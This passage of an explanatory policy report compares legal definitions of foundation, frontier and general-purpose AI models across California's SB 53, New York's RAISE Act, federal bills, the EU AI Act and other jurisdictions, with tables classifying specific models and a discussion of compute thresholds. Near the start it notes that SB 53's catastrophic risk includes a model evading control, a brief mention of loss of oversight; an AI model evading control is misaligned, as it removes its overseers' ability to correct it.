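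The executive order required developers to judge whether a model was dangerous before they could classify it, whereas California's SB 53 has them classify it by breadth and compute, after which large developers must assess the danger. SB 53 defines that danger separately, as "catastrophic risk." This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

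Calling a model a "foundation model" has little effect by itself. DLA Piper describes SB 53 as regulating developers of "foundation models" and larger "frontier models", but the duties in the table apply only to frontier developers. The law encourages but does not require these developers to report incidents involving smaller foundation models.

Smaller foundation models do matter in one exception. A catastrophic risk doesn't include the risk from information already publicly available in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The exception can apply if a frontier model repeats instructions from a public website, but not if the only other public source is a smaller foundation model. A developer relying on the exception may therefore have to decide whether somebody else's model, trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, meets the three conditions for a foundation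 model.

California's legislature expected the definitions to become outdated, so the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether companies can classify themselves before training, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The review doesn't cover "foundation model", although its three conditions are harder to verify than a compute total. In the law's findings, the legislature also acknowledges that models behind the frontier may become dangerous and need further legislation.

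### New York's change of definition

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill defined a frontier model as any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It did not require broad training data or a wide range of tasks, so a weather model above both thresholds would have counted. The bill also covered models trained on a frontier model's outputs if their own compute cost more than $5 million.

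Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments. The amendments largely adopt the approach of California's SB 53, in which a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and the main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

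The table compares the wordings, using New York's before the amendments.

| Condition | Executive Order 14110 | 2023 transparency bill | New York, as first passed | SB 53 frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Self-supervision | "Generally" | "Generally" | No | No |
| Size or compute | Tens of billions of parameters | Generally a billion parameters | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations |
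| Wide range of uses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Designed for generality | No | No | No | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Training compute has largely replaced parameter count and danger as a criterion in legal definitions. A company can calculate compute, whereas judging danger takes extensive testing of a model that may not be finished. The self-supervision criterion disappeared without a replacement, but this matters little because almost all models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations start with self-supervised training. Requiring it would exclude hardly any of them and could give developers grounds to dispute whether the law covers their models.

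### Federal proposals in 2026

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 created another category, "covered frontier models." According to the Congressional Research Service, the order aims to expand voluntary national security oversight of these models. Like the 2023 order, it treats advanced models as potential dual-use tools, but it does not require formal licensing or clearance before release.

Congress has meanwhile considered several bills. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would have blocked for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This would have made the federal definition the most important one for developers.

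The FRONTIER Act followed in July. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan were among its sponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. Its definition is close to California's. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later substantial modification. A frontier developer is any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained such a model or started to train one, regardless of how much compute the entity itself used. Company B in the earlier example would therefore find it harder to avoid being covered if its fine-tuning counted as training the model.

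Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that would vary with a developer's size, including documentation for each model, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Under the bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's risk mitigation provides adequate protection if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. Two developers with the same compute total could therefore need different levels of protection, depending on the benefits they expect.

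By early December, Congress had a revised FRONTIER Act and two stronger proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what happens to a model once it is covered:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
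- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so SB 53's definitions would still matter if one passed. But misclassifying a model or company would have more serious consequences. A company that wrongly believes it is outside SB 53 fails to publish a report, while under MONITOR the same mistake could mean releasing a model without a license.

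The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill defines these categories by what a system can do, so a developer couldn't determine whether a system was covered just by counting the operations used to train it. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the ban would cover AI already in use. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

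### Definitions in twenty other jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues used SB 53's threshold in August 2026 to choose which jurisdictions to study. They wanted places that regulate general-purpose AI but do not host a frontier developer, so a country qualified only if, according to published estimates, no company based there had trained a model above the threshold. France and Canada were close cases because of Mistral AI and Cohere, but both companies fell below it.

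Five researchers searched official texts from twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They looked for laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and excluded news reports and summaries. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a subtype such as generative AI, or if it addressed risks specific to such models, such as loss of human control. Using a term like "foundation model" didn't count as defining it. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

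The search produced 101 documents, of which 42 define the class or something equivalent. The other 59 contain relevant provisions but no definition, so a company has to infer from context whether its model is covered. The count of 42 is generous, because 12 of those documents define only generative AI, by the kind of content it produces, and mention none of the study's six features of general-purpose AI. The definitions in the remaining 30 mention at least one.

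Definitions are more common outside binding law, where 37 of 81 documents contain one. The five binding documents that define the class are:

- the EU AI Act
- South Korea's 2025 Framework Act on AI
- the 2026 decree that implements the Korean act
- a 2024 Australian online safety standard
- a 2025 Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts

The number may be four, because the study's bibliography lists the Brazilian resolution as soft law. Either way, only the EU and South Korea impose binding, economy-wide duties on providers, including the companies that build the models. The Australian standard binds suppliers of internet services, and the Brazilian resolution governs how courts adopt AI.

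Most jurisdictions also use definitions that a company can't apply by calculation. Seventeen of the twenty have at least one definition, and fifteen of those rely on a written description, the type of content produced, or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability trigger, such as a compute threshold, and let officials designate a model.

Schwab and colleagues drew their six features partly from the AI Act, then found that only the EU's definitions cover all six. They acknowledge that this choice partly explains the result. The result therefore shows only that other jurisdictions have chosen different features, not that the EU's definitions are the best.

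### How many definitions mention "unlabeled" data

The study places 22 definitions in its category for vast unlabeled data, and they come from 13 of the 17 jurisdictions that define the class. This feature is the only one of the six that appears in the domestic definitions of France and Germany.

The category also includes self-supervised learning, so the count doesn't show how many definitions use the word "unlabeled". The US texts were outside the study, but they illustrate the problem. The definition in Executive Order 14110 never mentions labels, but it would probably fit the category because it includes the phrase "generally uses self-supervision". SB 53's definition would not fit, though it can cover the same language model.

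Schwab and colleagues report no separate figure for the word "unlabeled". If they coded the definitions consistently, at most 22 require or mention vast unlabeled data in those terms. Their public dataset contains the original wording of all 52 definitions, with English translations where needed, so a reader could count them directly. The reader would need to be careful with the translations, because a translator can render the same phrase as either "unlabeled" or "raw", which can mean different things.

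The coding also involved judgment. Anthropic's Claude Opus helped the researchers extract 44 of the 52 definitions, 13 of them with machine translation, and a person checked each result against the source. A person checking the source can spot a misquotation more easily than they can decide whether "vast data" implies unlabeled data.

### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's act places safety duties on the operators of AI systems whose cumulative training compute passes a threshold. The act lets the government set the threshold, and the implementing decree puts it at 10²⁶ operations, the same as in California. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

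Korea's other main category, "high-impact" AI, depends on use and covers systems that can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending. A narrow program that screens loan applications can therefore fall under the act. Schwab and colleagues found that Korea's definitions mention large scale, unlabeled data, advanced performance and high impact, but not a variety of tasks. The act can cover a language model because of its compute or its use, whether or not the model is general-purpose.

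Korean law also defines systems rather than models. Its duties fall on "AI business operators", which include both companies that develop AI and companies that build it into products. This makes it less likely that no company is responsible for a risky product, but the definitions alone don't establish which of two companies must carry out a given duty.

For its 2023 AI Safety Summit, the United Kingdom government described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and at least match the most advanced models of the day. This definition is based on capability and has no numerical threshold. Its standard rises whenever a better model comes out, so a model could meet it at release and fall short a year later without changing.

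That would be a serious defect in a law that imposed duties, because a company would have to keep comparing its model with its competitors' models. It does little harm in the UK, because none of the six UK definitions in the study, compared with South Korea's four, is in binding law. The government tests advanced models itself, and developers take part by agreement. Its definition helps officials choose which models to study, and they can change their minds without putting any company in breach of the law.

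## Which models each definition covers

For each of the eight models below, at least two of the five definitions give different results. The IBM column uses a strict reading of "unlabeled", which requires the training targets to come from the data themselves at every stage. The EU column combines Article 3(63) with the Commission's compute test, and the last column uses "foundation model", the wider of SB 53's two classes.

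| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Stanford | IBM, read literally | EU general-purpose model | Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | SB 53 foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (chat) | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Olmo 3 7B Think (small language model) | About 2.6 × 10²³ | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| BERT (fills in missing words) | Below 10²³ | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
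| CLIP (matches images with text) | Below 10²⁵ | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Whisper (transcribes speech) | Below 10²⁵ | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
| Segment Anything (outlines objects) | About 9 × 10²¹ | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
| ESM3 (designs proteins) | About 10²⁴ | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta's outline checker (fine-tuned Llama 3.2) | No published total | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No |

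Few developers of leading chat models publish their training compute. The table includes Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, because the research group Epoch AI has estimated its compute. For Olmo 3, we used the usual formula of 6 × parameters × training tokens, counting tokens from all three stages in which the model predicts the next token: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (6.08 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.6 × 10²³. Meta trained Segment Anything on 256 chips for 68 hours, which comes to about 9 × 10²¹ at the chip speed and 50 percent utilization that the Commission assumes for its image generator.

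An upper limit on training compute is enough for the other models. BERT, with 340 million parameters, would have needed about 49 trillion training tokens to reach 10²³ FLOP, more than any model in the Commission's annex used. CLIP and Whisper are not on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Chat models and the compute thresholds

Grok 4 and Olmo 3 fail IBM's definition because their post-training depends on answers or judgments from outside the text. Of the eight models, only BERT clearly meets it when "unlabeled" covers every stage of training.

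Olmo 3, with 7 billion parameters, is too small to meet the executive order's definition, which required tens of billions. Whether Grok 4 meets it depends on whether the model performs very well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, which can't be determined from its total compute. If the order had still been in force, xAI would have had to report Grok 4 either way, because the interim reporting rule depended only on compute.

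The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats frontier models, the order's dual-use foundation models and the EU's models with systemic risk as approximately the same class. However, the definitions differ on models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates from the parameters and training data of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B that its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. EU law presumes that the model has systemic risk, but California law doesn't class it as a frontier model.

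Outsiders often can't tell which side of California's threshold a model is on. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, and labels its central estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ speculative. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, the group infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. In a test on models whose compute is known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of up to that size in either direction would put OpenAI's GPT-4.5, estimated at 6.4 × 10²⁵, anywhere from 2.9 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶, a range that crosses California's threshold but not the EU's.

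More models will cross California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations even if the law doesn't change. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to exceed it. Extrapolating the trend, the group projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

The EU's lower threshold divides image and video generators in a similar way. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 generates images from text, but its reported training compute is below 10²³ FLOP, so it fails the Commission's test and could qualify only as an exception. Epoch AI suspects that training OpenAI's video generator Sora took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If so, Sora passes the test and EU law presumes that it has systemic risk, even though it doesn't produce text.

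### BERT and CLIP

Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, uses Stanford's wording to define general-purpose models and treats "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI model" as the American and European names for the same thing. Park counts BERT as a general-purpose model and CLIP as "arguably" one. The table doesn't support treating the names as equivalent, because BERT and CLIP both meet Stanford's definition and neither clearly meets the EU's.

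The disagreement over BERT is about whether tasks learned in fine-tuning count toward its range of tasks. Park's test is whether people can adapt the model to many uses, and thousands of developers have done that with BERT. Article 3(63) refers to what the model is capable of and doesn't mention adaptation. As released, BERT fills in blanks and needs further training for almost anything else. It also fails both parts of the Commission's test because it is too small and can't write a passage of text.

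CLIP has a better claim, because a user can type in new categories without training it further. But it fails the Commission's test because it only scores how well a picture and a phrase match, and generates neither. The European Commission's 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, expressly allowed models that can't generate text or images to qualify if they were comparably general and capable. The final guidelines keep only a general exception for versatile models that fail the test. Whether CLIP could use this exception depends on whether a regulator counts recognizing dog breeds, sorting holiday photographs and searching a picture archive as three tasks, as a user would, or as one, since CLIP does the same matching in each.

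It is also unclear whether BERT and CLIP meet SB 53's condition that a foundation model be "designed for generality of output". BERT directly outputs a word or a list of numbers, and CLIP outputs a score. Neither model is general if "output" means these direct results, but both might be if it means what a finished product can do with the model. There is little reason to litigate the question, because both models are far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

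### Whisper and Segment Anything

Taken literally, IBM's definition excludes Whisper and Segment Anything because Whisper learned from audio labeled with transcripts and Segment Anything from images labeled with outlines. EU law also excludes them, but because their range of tasks is too narrow.

If OpenAI had found a way to train Whisper on recordings alone, its training data would count as "unlabeled", but Whisper would still be a transcriber and so would not be a general-purpose AI model in the EU. If OpenAI had instead kept the transcripts and also trained Whisper to converse, summarize and write code, with enough compute to pass the Commission's test, it would probably be a general-purpose AI model in the EU, but IBM's wording would still exclude it.

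It is unclear whether Whisper and Segment Anything meet Stanford's definition, which allows labeled training data but requires a wide range of tasks. Whisper's training data cover English and 96 other languages, so transcription could count as one task or as 97. Segment Anything only outlines objects, but its tasks are many if we count the products built on it, from photo editors to medical software.

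### ESM3

EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, which has up to 98 billion parameters, to fill in hidden parts of protein data, including amino-acid sequences, three-dimensional structures and keywords describing what a protein does. Stanford HAI counts protein models as foundation models, so the table lists ESM3 as a "yes" under its definition. IBM's definition is harder to apply because the keywords are labels in the ordinary sense, even though ESM3 was trained to fill them in like the rest of the data.

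ESM3 was trained with ten times the compute that the European Commission's test requires, but it does not meet the output requirement because it generates proteins rather than language, pictures or video. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk. ESM3's compute is only a tenth of the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, so the paper bases its argument on the model's specialized inputs and outputs, and on peer-reviewed work that presents it as a frontier model for protein design.

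That evidence concerns ESM3's capability, but its generality is harder to determine. The Commission can designate only general-purpose AI models, so ESM3 must first perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission considers a model narrow if it only models weather or physical systems, and it could treat a protein model the same way, even though a biologist may see enzyme design and antibody design as different tasks. Schwab and colleagues define generality by the range of tasks a model can perform, not by its performance relative to other models, and they treat frontier AI as a subset of general-purpose AI. On that view, being the best protein model would not be enough to make ESM3 frontier AI.

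A model's breadth mattered less under the rescinded executive order, because the order's interim reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences applied whether or not a model met its definition. ESM3's compute is ten times that threshold.

### A language model with one job

Meta fine-tuned Llama 3.2 into a checker that accepts or rejects proposed outlines for SAM 3's training data. The checker is extremely narrow if judged by its job, but broad pretraining shaped its parameters, and it may still be able to do other things.

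Under Stanford's definition, it is unclear which of these counts as a foundation model. Under the Commission's rule on modified models, further training by the original provider doesn't create a new model, so the checker is legally a version of Llama 3.2 and shares its classification. This result is odd because the checker, judged alone, would probably not qualify under Article 3(63). It would probably not qualify under SB 53 either, because Meta did not design it for generality of output.

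An outside company is subject to the one-third rule instead. A shop that fine-tunes Olmo 3 to sort its email would become the provider of a modified model only if it used about 2 trillion tokens or more. The narrow purpose of the fine-tuning does not affect this threshold.

### If "unlabeled" were a binding condition

If the EU added "trained on unlabeled data" to Article 3(63) as a requirement, the definition could cover fewer models but not more. Whisper, Segment Anything and BERT would therefore stay outside it. Only providers of models the law covers now could benefit, because their models might no longer meet the definition.

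The effect would depend on what "unlabeled" means and which stages of training the term applies to. The table shows the results of applying two meanings to the two models that clearly qualify today.

| Meaning of "unlabeled" | Stages covered | Grok 4 | Olmo 3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody annotated the data for this training | All | Unclear, data unpublished | Unclear, other models supplied most of the labels |
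| Nobody annotated the data for this training | Pretraining only | Unclear, data unpublished | Unclear, other models wrote some of the text |
| The targets come from the input | All | Outside the law | Outside the law |
| The targets come from the input | Pretraining only | Still covered | Still covered |

Under the first meaning, a regulator has to find out who annotated each dataset and why. Even for Olmo 3, whose training data are public, whether the law covers the model depends on whether machine annotation counts. If only human annotation counts, a developer that replaced its human raters with software would bring its model under the law, while a model whose developer kept them would not be covered. If machine annotation also counts, the synthetic questions and answers added late in pretraining could exempt Olmo 3, even though all the synthetic text at that stage makes up less than 1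 percent of the tokens.

A developer could exploit either version by paying a few people to annotate a small batch of examples, adding the batch to trillions of tokens of web text, and arguing that its data were no longer unlabeled. A legislature could set a maximum share of labeled data, but it would then need a rule for measuring that share.

The second meaning is easier to apply, because a regulator only has to look at how the training program produces its targets. But for the condition to work, the law must limit it to pretraining. If the condition applied to every training stage, supervised fine-tuning would exempt nearly every current chat model.

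The two meanings also classify models trained on paired data differently. Two developers could train identical models for conversation, transcription and translation on the same recordings and transcripts. Under the first meaning, a developer that found the transcripts online would have legal duties, but one that commissioned them would not. Under the second meaning, both would be exempt.

### What each developer owes today

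A provider's EU duties begin when it places a model on the market, which includes uploading it for free download. The Act's definition of making a model available requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free. The Allen Institute for AI is a nonprofit, so it could argue that releasing Olmo 3 doesn't meet this condition. If that argument fails, the institute must at least produce the copyright policy and training summary that the Act requires even for open-source models.

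A separate California law has no compute threshold. According to the summary of existing law in the text of SB 53 on CalMatters, this law applies to generative AI systems and services released since January 2022 and available to the public in California, and it requires their developers to post documentation about the training data. It does not cover BERT or CLIP, which were released before 2022.

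The table lists only the duties that arise from each model itself. OpenAI, Google and Meta have further duties because of their other models.

| Model and developer | EU duties for general-purpose models | SB 53 | California's training-data law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, xAI | All, including those for systemic risk, by 2 August 2027 | Yes, as a frontier model | Yes |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, Allen Institute for AI | Copyright policy and training summary, if the release is commercial | None | Probably |
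| BERT, Google | None | None | No |
| CLIP, OpenAI | None before August 2027, unclear afterward | None | No |
| Whisper, OpenAI | None | None | Unclear |
| Segment Anything, Meta | None | None | Unclear |
| ESM3, EvolutionaryScale | None before August 2027, unclear afterward | None | Unclear |
| Outline checker, Meta | None while its use is purely internal and exempt | None | No, unless Meta offers it to the public |

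The 2027 dates apply because Grok 4, CLIP and ESM3 came out before August 2025, when the EU duties took effect. Olmo 3 came out later that year, so it gets no delay. A nonprofit may therefore have EU duties now for a small model, while xAI has until August 2027 to bring Grok 4, which used about 2,000 times the compute, into compliance. Any new model xAI places on the EU market has to comply from the start.

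SB 53 also requires less of xAI for Grok 4 than for a newer model. The law requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, but Grok 4 was already on sale when the law took effect in January 2026. xAI still has the other duties of a frontier developer, and those of a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together pass the revenue threshold.

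## What a legal definition should rest on

A legislature that regulates general-purpose AI usually wants to prevent harm, which it can't measure in advance. It therefore defines the regulated models by some other feature, and the law works only as long as that feature tracks the harm. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s shows how a law can fail when it doesn't. Its drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, so they banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of terms and definitions from the Institute for Law & AI, uses this case to warn against poorly chosen legal terms for AI.

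Lawmakers could define general-purpose AI by how developers train a model, what it can do, how much compute or which data went into it, how people use it, or who built it. A definition based on any of these can cover models that pose little danger and miss models that pose a lot.

### Training method

The argument for basing a definition on the training method is that developers know the method long before release, and that self-supervised training on broad data makes current models general. Wang and colleagues call self-supervision "perhaps the most distinctive feature" of general-purpose models. They argue that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning don't change this, because both start from a model that already works.

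Self-supervision doesn't guarantee generality, though, since protein and weather models can use it and still be narrow. It also isn't the only way to build a system that handles many tasks. *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)* (Triguero, Molina and colleagues, 2023) treats foundation models as a subset of general-purpose systems. Its other examples include programs that use a set of tasks to discover new learning algorithms, without pretraining on broad data.

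A law that names a technique also gives companies a reason to switch techniques. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU rules on genetically modified crops. The rules targeted recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce the same commercially useful traits. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones.

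AI developers might escape a definition that requires purely unlabeled training data just by adding a few labeled examples, but they would find it much harder to abandon self-supervision.

Mentioning a training method in a legal definition can cause confusion, even if the method is only an example. The EU definition covers models "including where" they use self-supervision. The editors' note to *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), omits those words when it quotes the definition, so self-supervision reads like a requirement. If specialists working for the Commission can make this mistake, companies can too, and a legislature loses little by leaving the method out.

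### Range of tasks

The range of tasks is closest to what "general-purpose" means, and it doesn't depend on any technique. The difficulty is measuring it. Uuk and colleagues examine four approaches:

- **Quantity** counts the distinct tasks a system could do. Officials would have to keep updating the list of tasks, and a developer could aim to stay just below the required number.
- **Performance** measures how well the system does those tasks, which excludes programs that do many things badly. It relies on benchmarks, which may measure the wrong thing, and a developer could understate its system's abilities.
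- **Adaptability** measures how easily the system takes on new tasks, for example from a few examples in a prompt. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found prompts that gave them access to the model's other abilities. However, some systems with many uses can't adapt in this way.
- **Emergence** looks for abilities that appear as a system grows. Finding them is good evidence of generality, but researchers can't reliably predict them, and failing to find any proves little.

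Uuk and colleagues propose a threshold for each of the four approaches and would classify a system as general-purpose if it passed any one of them. A developer would have to keep its system below every threshold to avoid that classification, but the rule would also cover more systems. BERT, for example, might qualify because people can adapt it easily.

Triguero and colleagues discuss another proposed definition, which drops the words "be adapted to" on the grounds that they make the definition too broad. A BERT model fine-tuned for translation, for example, can't easily do anything else. Triguero and colleagues prefer to keep adaptation because they are describing a research field, and a definition limited to the riskiest models would leave out useful work. A legislature has more reason to drop it, since including every adaptable model would impose duties on many developers whose models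 pose little risk.

### Measuring abilities instead of counting tasks

In October 2025, the European Commission (2025) presented six outside studies on how to assess general-purpose models. The one by Burden and colleagues avoids counting tasks. It starts from a list of 14 mental abilities, based partly on theories of human intelligence, and selects four that a general-purpose model should have:

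- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualization, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Measuring these abilities starts with a language model, which uses written rules to rate how much of each ability a test question demands. A question might require little searching but difficult reasoning. The recommended collection has more than 16,000 rated questions. Evaluators give the questions to the model under test and analyze the answers separately for each ability. To measure reasoning at a given level, they leave out questions that demand a higher level of any other ability, so that a failure probably reflects weak reasoning. The model's score for an ability is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time.

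The evaluators then combine the four scores. Suppose a model scores 4 on three abilities and 1 on the fourth. Its ordinary average is 3.25, its geometric mean is about 2.83 and its harmonic mean is about 2.29. With a threshold of 3, the model counts as general-purpose only if the regulator uses the ordinary average, which lets strong scores make up for a weak one. Burden and colleagues compare these methods but leave the choice of method and threshold to policymakers.

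This approach would settle some arguments about how to count tasks. Translation among 100 languages may be counted as one task or thousands, but either way it mainly tests comprehension and expression. A speech recognizer like Whisper would not count as much more general if it covered more languages, because it still could not be tested on solving logic problems.

Competence is harder to define. Burden and colleagues suggest tying the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. Checking a level 5 question directly would then require testing on the order of 100,000 people. Regulators would also have to decide whether the model may use tools during the test, since a calculator or web search can change the result.

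The method also requires a finished model, so a company couldn't use it to classify a model before training it. The scores also don't measure how dangerous a model is. A protein-design model might fail all four tests because it can't express its answers in a suitable form, yet still help someone design a pathogen.

A companion Joint Research Centre study considers when a modified model should count as a new one. One option is to compare the model's abilities or answers before and after the change. Another is to rely on indirect measures, such as the amount of compute or data used to modify it. Comparing abilities could detect a change like Olmo 3's midtraining, which the EU's current one-third test would miss.

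### Training compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter. They argue that more compute generally reduces a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risks. Because each of these links is imperfect, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

They favor it anyway because it is practical. A developer can estimate compute before training, and a company that rents out chips can help verify the figure without seeing the model's design or data. A developer that evades the threshold by cutting compute while using the same methods will generally get a weaker model. A threshold can also spare small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million in rented computing power.

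Sara Hooker disputed the link between compute and risk in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), the Aspen Digital handbook on legal definitions, cites Hooker for the point that better data and model designs can improve capabilities without more compute.

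Gupta and colleagues offer evidence for a similar objection. On a test of outlining objects in images, a specialized model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7, while a broader model with 3 billion scored 73.4. This is weak evidence against a threshold for general-purpose models, because a specialized model can beat a broader one at one task without being general-purpose itself. In another of their examples, image classifiers became more accurate in under a year while the operations they needed fell by 42 percent, from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion. These are the operations needed to process an image, since they are far too few to be training totals, and the legal thresholds don't count them.

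Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. In their view, crossing a threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should then determine most of the safeguards. This works well for harmless models that cross the threshold, because testing can release them from further duties, but less well for dangerous models below it, because they might go untested. Heim and Koessler rely on other laws to cover some of these dangerous models and suggest adding other measures as compute becomes less informative.

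Lawmakers have so far accepted the trade-off. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), they use compute mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. When they wrote, fine-tuning typically used about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, so counting it would have changed the classification only of models within about 1 percent of the threshold. If reinforcement learning uses half as much compute as pretraining, counting it changes the classification of every model whose pretraining used between two thirds of the threshold and the full amount. Now that developers rely more on post-training, the EU and California have good reason to count it.

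Even a count of all training compute can miss most of the improvement from post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model pretrained with 10²⁵ operations could perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶. If post-training used only 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, the official total would be 1.01 × 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold, even though the model would perform like one well above it.

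Longer reasoning creates a further gap between a model's training compute and its capabilities, because it happens after training. A model that uses 100 billion parameters on each token needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens, but about 2 × 10¹⁶ if it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The extra operations may let it solve a much harder problem. Adams and colleagues say it is unclear whether California's definition accounts for such reasoning. Its wording suggests it probably doesn't, because it counts the compute used to train and modify a model, not to run it.

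Heim and Koessler's two-stage approach can address some of this. They want evaluators to test a model with improvements that bring out its full capabilities, and evaluators could also let it reason for as long as a well-funded user could afford. But these tests help only if the model crosses the compute threshold or something else leads a regulator to test it. A compute filter therefore needs to be paired with another way to select models, such as the Commission's power to designate models below its systemic-risk threshold.

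It is also unclear whether thresholds should rise or fall over time. One reason to lower them is that better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute, but falling prices also let smaller companies train models above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so a $70 million training run would cost about $35 million after that time.

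The effective compute threshold in New York's original bill would have risen as compute prices fell, because the bill required compute costs above $100 million as well as 10²⁶ operations. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Once prices halve, it buys 2.9 × 10²⁶. Such a rule protects smaller companies, but it would exempt increasingly capable models.

### Training data

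Gupta and colleagues would focus on a model's data rather than its size. They argue that a small model with the right data can match a much larger one, and that laws already cover some of the most sensitive material, including personal information, classified documents and child sexual abuse material. If developers remove such material before training, a model is very unlikely to reproduce it. Gupta and colleagues also want standard documentation of where datasets come from and what they contain.

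This proposal has little to do with whether data are labeled. A file of credit card numbers is equally sensitive with or without labels, so a regulator would have to look at its contents.

Gupta and colleagues also describe a problem that filtering training data can't solve. A model can combine harmless facts into something new, such as by using introductory physics and chemistry textbooks to work out how to build a toy rocket. A developer can't filter out the rocket instructions because they aren't in the training data. Models also receive new data during use, through prompts and searches of outside databases, which filtering the training set doesn't affect.

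The proposal doesn't yet provide a way to classify models, because Gupta and colleagues leave the definition of a "data point" and the amount of data that produces new abilities to future work. Data sensitivity is also a poor measure of generality, since a hospital's single-purpose model may contain far more private information than a chatbot. Rules about data contents can prevent certain leaks and illegal outputs, but they work as separate duties rather than as a definition of general-purpose AI.

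### Use

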